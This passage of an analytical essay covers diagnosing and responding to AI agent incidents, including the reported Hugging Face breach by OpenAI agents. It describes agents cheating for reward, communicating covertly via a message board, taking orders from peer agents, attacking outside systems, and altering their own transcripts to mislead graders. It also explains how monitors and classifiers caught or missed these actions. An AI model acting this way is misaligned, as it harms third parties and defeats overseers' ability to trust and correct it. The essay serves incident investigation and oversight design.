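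The upper row is common in at least one setting. In the image experiments by Yang, Chen and colleagues, about two in five fixable errors disappeared with either a better description or a better reasoner. *DeFA* likewise notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have several acceptable answers, even though its creators inserted the errors themselves.

If correcting either of two errors fixes a failed run, rerunning it can't show which error to label as the cause. Who&When picks the earlier error by convention, and AgentScope picks the one that best explains the outcome. The error that isn't picked is still just as much a cause. An investigator who needs a single label can use such a rule, but should also record the other repairs that worked and how often each repair worked.

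## Which distinctions change oversight and incident response?

Finding where a failure began takes time, and the investigator may still be unsure at the end. Distinguishing between two origins is worth the effort if it changes what someone should do. An engineer may need a different fix, an operator may need a different monitor, and an investigator may need to trust the system's own account more or less.

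In the first hours of an incident, the origin of the failure often doesn't change the response. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, caught an autonomous agent in its systems and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI announced that its models were behind it. Hugging Face had to shut the models out whether they had misunderstood their task or were knowingly breaking a rule.

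### What each origin calls for

The false test report showed that the repair depends on where the failure arises. The choice of monitor and how much to trust the system's own account also depend on it. A system that misreads its input needs a clearer input or better perception. A monitor can catch the error only if it has its own access to the source. For example, a script can take the number of failing tests directly from the test software and compare it with the agent's report. A lie detector should find nothing, because the system believes its report, and a second copy of the same model may make the same error.

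A system's own records are useful but limited evidence of a misreading. The labels Uber's car logged before the Tempe crash misidentified the woman, but they accurately recorded how the software had classified her. Investigators still needed other evidence to establish what was on the road.

When a system ignores evidence, an outside control, such as a blocking rule or a person's approval, has to keep its actions consistent with that evidence. Giving the system more hints may achieve little, as the replays of Mythos 5 showed. A monitor should assess the evidence and the proposed action independently of the system's reasoning, which may contain a persuasive argument for carrying on.

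That reasoning can show investigators which arguments the system used, but not what made it favour them. Its answers to later questions have the same weakness. Anthropic found that a model often answered "What's going on?" differently from "Are you connected to the real internet?" When asked just after it had committed to publishing the malicious package, Mythos 5 acknowledged biased reasoning only about 23% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, given the same record, acknowledged it almost every time. A newer model may therefore give a more reliable account of a failure than the model that failed, although it may also criticise another model's conduct more readily than its own.

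If a system knowingly misreports, the developer should stop relying on its reports and change whatever gave it a reason to misreport, such as a training reward or a task it could not finish honestly. The safest way to monitor the system is to compare each report with records it cannot edit. An admission is useful evidence because the system had a reason to hide the fact, but a denial is weak evidence.

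Investigators may need to check even the transcripts for tampering. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that METR found OpenAI's agents had researched how to alter or delete their own transcripts, because they believed a grader would read them. About 7% of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained successful alterations, all of them small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones.

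Developers can also spoil this evidence. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in a fraction of its training runs. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its reasoning.

Anthropic wrote in September that, despite these problems, it still trusted chains of thought and answers to follow-up questions more than edited replays or readings of activations, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Its mistake in July was to rely on the model's account alone.

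### How much is a diagnosis worth?

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has filed a false report, and the developer thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent misread its input and a 40% chance that it knowingly misreported. A clearer input would prevent 90% of recurrences if the agent misread its input, but only 10% if it knowingly misreported. An outside check, such as a script that compares every report with the test results, would prevent 80% in either case.

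| Developer's choice | If misperception (0.6) | If knowing misreport (0.4) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearer input | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.58 |
| Outside checks | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Perfect diagnosis, then the better remedy | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

The overall figure weights each case by its probability. For a clearer input, it is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58.

A developer who has to choose a remedy without knowing what caused a failure should choose outside checks, even though misperception is the more likely cause and clearer input is the best remedy for it. A perfect diagnosis would improve on that choice by only 0.06.

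A less than perfect diagnosis adds less, and sometimes nothing. If p is the probability of misperception, a clearer input prevents 0.1 + 0.8p of recurrences, which is more than 0.8 only when p is above 0.875. Now suppose an investigation identifies the right cause 80% of the time, whichever cause it is. If it blames misperception, the probability of misperception rises from 0.6 to

(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.857.

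That is still below 0.875, so the developer should choose outside checks whatever the investigation finds. The investigation provides information about the cause, but that information has no value for this decision. An investigation with 90% accuracy would add about 0.03.

These results depend on having one remedy that works well for both causes. If outside checks prevented only 50% of recurrences, perhaps because no test covers much of the agent's work, the best choice without a diagnosis would be a clearer input, which would prevent 58%. A perfect diagnosis would raise that to 74%, and one that was right 80% of the time to 66%.

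The developer could also adopt both remedies without diagnosing the failure. If the remedies work independently, they would prevent 98% of recurrences after a misperception and 82% after a knowing misreport, or about 92% overall. That is better than a perfect diagnosis followed by a single remedy. Diagnosis is therefore most valuable when the remedies are too expensive to combine, or when no available remedy works well against every likely cause.

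### Contain first, but don't restart too soon

The example leaves out how long containment and diagnosis take. Blocking an agent's access can take minutes, while Anthropic needed six weeks to revise its diagnosis, so a developer should normally contain an incident before explaining it. Containment can still fail, as OpenAI's experience shows.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that should have been working in isolation but were leaving each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. In early July, their activity caused an outage. The security team blocked one route to extra privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the server, which also wiped the messages. OpenAI then resumed its security evaluations. Its timeline dates the rebuild to 8 July. That same day, agents regained internet access and set up a new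 message board, and within days they had broken into Hugging Face.

OpenAI had closed a route without finding out why agents were looking for routes. One of its teams had seen an agent using the message board in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board or understand the messages' significance. After an incident like this, a developer should keep the risky activity stopped until someone can explain it, or until the containment will hold whatever the explanation is.

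OpenAI has since moved in that direction. Responders to its most severe alerts should now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

Containment can also make diagnosis harder. OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model behind most of the attack. Henry reports that METR could not query this model, and that OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. METR and Redwood Research had about 1,300 transcripts and six days on site, but without the model they could not test an explanation by editing a run and replaying it. A developer that quarantines a model should keep a secure way for investigators to run it.

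Diagnosis is easier to justify once the immediate danger is over. Containment may be blocking useful work, or the same model may be running in places the containment doesn't cover. The developer may also be about to train a successor, and a training change that targets the wrong cause could leave the behaviour in place.

### Which monitors would have caught the attacks?

Anthropic ran several of its monitors on the records of the three incidents it had disclosed in July. The new monitors that block attempts to escape a test environment reliably caught the behaviour, but Anthropic had built them after the incidents, so this was not an independent test.

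Anthropic also tested the classifiers that stop customers from using its Fable and Opus 5 models for cyberattacks. The classifiers would have blocked all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the prompts described an offensive exercise. When Anthropic scored only the models' actions, the classifiers still flagged more than 40% of turns in each run, and one flag is enough to end a session. Developers can't use them in security tests, where they flag too much legitimate work, but an ordinary customer would have struggled to carry out such an attack with these models.

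Auto mode in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, checks an agent's proposed actions and denies the dangerous ones. The agent can then try something else. Auto mode would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, and the monitor was instructed to allow such exercises.

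In a limited number of replays, the models also responded differently to being blocked. Opus 4.7 generally stopped attacking the real target, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. This fits the diagnoses, since Opus 4.7 had wrongly assumed it had permission and a denial corrected that assumption.

An offline monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. It would have flagged the other two incidents, though in the internal model's case the flag would probably have depended on the model identifying the harm and writing about it.

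OpenAI reports a better result for the same kind of monitoring. It was not running this monitoring on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack, but it estimates that its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI also used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring of this behaviour. But some of these agents were easy to catch from what they wrote. One called the attack "arguably unauthorized" while reasoning about whether to continue.

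### Which safeguards depend on the diagnosis?

Anthropic had adopted many new safeguards by 31 August, nine days before it withdrew its July explanation. It could do so because several of them work regardless of what the models believed. The table includes the training changes Anthropic was making at the same time.

| Safeguard | Does it depend on why the models acted? |
|---|---|
| Block an attempted escape before it runs, end the task and alert a person | No |
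| Isolate test environments better, and verify before each evaluation that they are sealed | No |
| State which targets and actions each prompt permits | Partly, because it helps most if the model was unsure of its limits |
| Write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access" | Partly, because it assumes that the false statement misled the models |
| Confirm that every challenge has a solution | Partly, because it assumes that dead ends push models out of bounds |
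| Fix or remove training tasks that reward cheating | Yes |
| Train on tasks that reward the model for accepting a legitimate obstacle | Yes |

If the July explanation had been right, the safeguards for prompts and test environments might have been enough, because a model with accurate information about its surroundings would have behaved well. The diagnosis of biased reasoning and recklessness gave Anthropic a reason to change training too, so the distinction changes the right response. Anthropic didn't need complete certainty to act on it. Its August post named both problems as preliminary findings while the company was still investigating what the models had known.

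Anthropic suspected that rewarded cheating in training had contributed to the July incidents. To test whether it could produce similar behaviour, Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 to be more willing to cheat for reward. In a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack, this version attacked in 38% of runs, while Anthropic recorded no attacks by any of the eight production models. The experiment shows that this kind of training can produce such attacks, but not that it caused the incidents. Anthropic does not think cheating in training was the only cause.

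Detecting the flawed tasks also doesn't ensure that they are removed. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems ranging from exploitable rewards to broken instructions. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer.

OpenAI names four patterns of misalignment behind the Hugging Face attack. Its agents cheated for reward, persisted with tasks that seemed impossible, communicated without permission and adopted goals from one another. OpenAI also acknowledges that it left safeguards out of its internal tests and was slow to escalate early warnings. Its figures show that the persistence was important. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks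 that agents discussed on the message board.

These patterns describe tendencies of the models, and agents can follow the same pattern for different reasons. Most agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating. They continued because the public version of the evaluation also checked how an agent found its answer, although OpenAI's version did not. Another agent recognised that the attack was outside its task and paused, but then treated a "GO" from a fellow agent as authorisation. Accurate information about the grading might have stopped the agents that cheated, but it would not have stopped one that took orders from its peers.

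OpenAI's changes to training match its diagnosis fairly closely. They reward models for stopping or asking when a task is broken, and teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions and stay within their permissions on long tasks. Other measures don't depend on the diagnosis. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations. It also found, in a test built after the incident, that running a model with ChatGPT's production software and system prompt could cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

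### Reading activations in production

Monitors that read a chain of thought become less useful if models write down less of their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gives two signs that this is happening. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

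Anthropic is therefore putting more effort into monitors that read activations. In the same statement, published on 3 December, Lindsey reports that Anthropic already runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The way one of these tools works helps explain that caution. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model under study to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. The descriptions still became more informative during training. In pre-release checks on Opus 4.6, they revealed cases in which the model believed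 it was being evaluated but did not say so.

Such a tool could help identify cases where a model knowingly misreports, which reading the chain of thought may miss. An imperfect detector is more useful if nobody has to act on its output alone. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with activation probes as its first layer. The later layers are a model that reviews the activity, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally people.

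### What the law requires and what investigators need

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out how they can comply. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft that would require signatories to report "the chain of events" that led to an incident, as far as they could reconstruct it, and "a root cause analysis". The final Code, published in July 2025, kept both requirements. It gives developers time to investigate. The initial report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, and the final one within 60 days of resolving the incident.

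California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires less explanation. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must give the date, a short description and the reasons the incident qualifies, but it need not include a root-cause analysis. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a 72-hour reporting limit and takes effect in January 2027.

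SB 53 makes the origin of a failure legally important in one respect. Its critical safety incidents include a model using deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. To know whether this provision applies, the developer has to judge whether the model was deceptive, because an error with the same effect but no deception might not qualify. A developer that waits for a firm diagnosis may miss the 15-day reporting deadline.

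A duty to explain an incident is of little use if the evidence no longer exists. Ezell and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the EU had not described how to carry out a root-cause analysis or what information to base it on. They propose that developers put some records in every incident report and keep more sensitive ones for investigators:

| Subject | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
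|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted logs, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and every other component, with timestamps |
| System | Exact version, and settings such as random seeds | Training and evaluation documents, and a log of changes to each version |
| Tools | Which tools the agent had and what they allowed it to do | What the agent tried to do, what each tool returned, and the tool's state before and after |

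These records go well beyond the short description that SB 53 requires. They cover most of what an investigator needs to tell the origins apart, starting with what the model actually received. An edited replay also requires the model itself, so Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access programmes for serious cases. These could include work on the developer's premises.

Privacy concerns and storage costs limit how much data a developer can keep. In 2025, Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years after a policy violation. It stored nothing for some approved customers with special agreements. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that developers can extend when an incident needs investigation or when an agent does risky work such as handling money.

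A short default retention period would erase the evidence of incidents that are discovered late. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident in August 2026, about seven months after it happened, and could do so because it still had the transcripts of its own tests. If a customer's agent had failed in the same way, a 30-day limit could have removed the evidence long before anyone looked.

Outside investigators also need access to records that a developer can't publish. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* sets out a plan to embed evaluators from several independent organisations in the company, where they would have access comparable to that of internal risk teams and would report incidents. The evaluators could then read sensitive records without the records leaving the company, although the public would still depend on what the evaluators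 were free to disclose.

### Should a developer be more responsible if its model knew?

People usually judge someone who knowingly causes harm more severely than someone who makes an honest mistake. Whether a model caused harm knowingly or by mistake should arguably carry some weight in judging its developer. A model that knowingly deceives people has a defect that its developer is best placed to fix, and the same defect may appear wherever customers use the model. Once the developer knows about the defect, it is much harder to excuse selling the model unchanged.

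There are also good reasons not to make responsibility depend on what the model knew. Whether or not the model understood what it was doing, the victim suffers the same loss and the developer may have been able to prevent it. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. A model's misunderstanding can even suggest that the people running the test were responsible, as it did when the prompts wrongly described the models as offline.

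A rule that punished developers more for "knowing" failures would also give them a reason not to look for evidence that the model knew. A company could avoid reading activations or running replays, and attribute the failure to confusion. Outsiders would struggle to prove otherwise, since the available evidence often leaves the question open. A company might also use a finding that the model knew to present it as a rogue actor for which the company was not responsible.

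A developer should answer for the original harm according to the risks it could have foreseen and the precautions it took, so the argument against considering what information the model had is stronger there. That information matters more for what the developer has to do afterwards, such as retraining the model, warning customers or restricting its use.

Investigators can examine the developer's own decisions without settling what the model knew. Anthropic chose to release a version of Mythos 5 in which its tests had shown a small decline in alignment, although this was within the normal variation between training runs. In the Hugging Face case, the company's chief executive, Clement Delangue, told reporters that he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part. That leaves open whether OpenAI should have prevented the attack, given that one of its teams had seen an agent using the message board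 about six weeks earlier.
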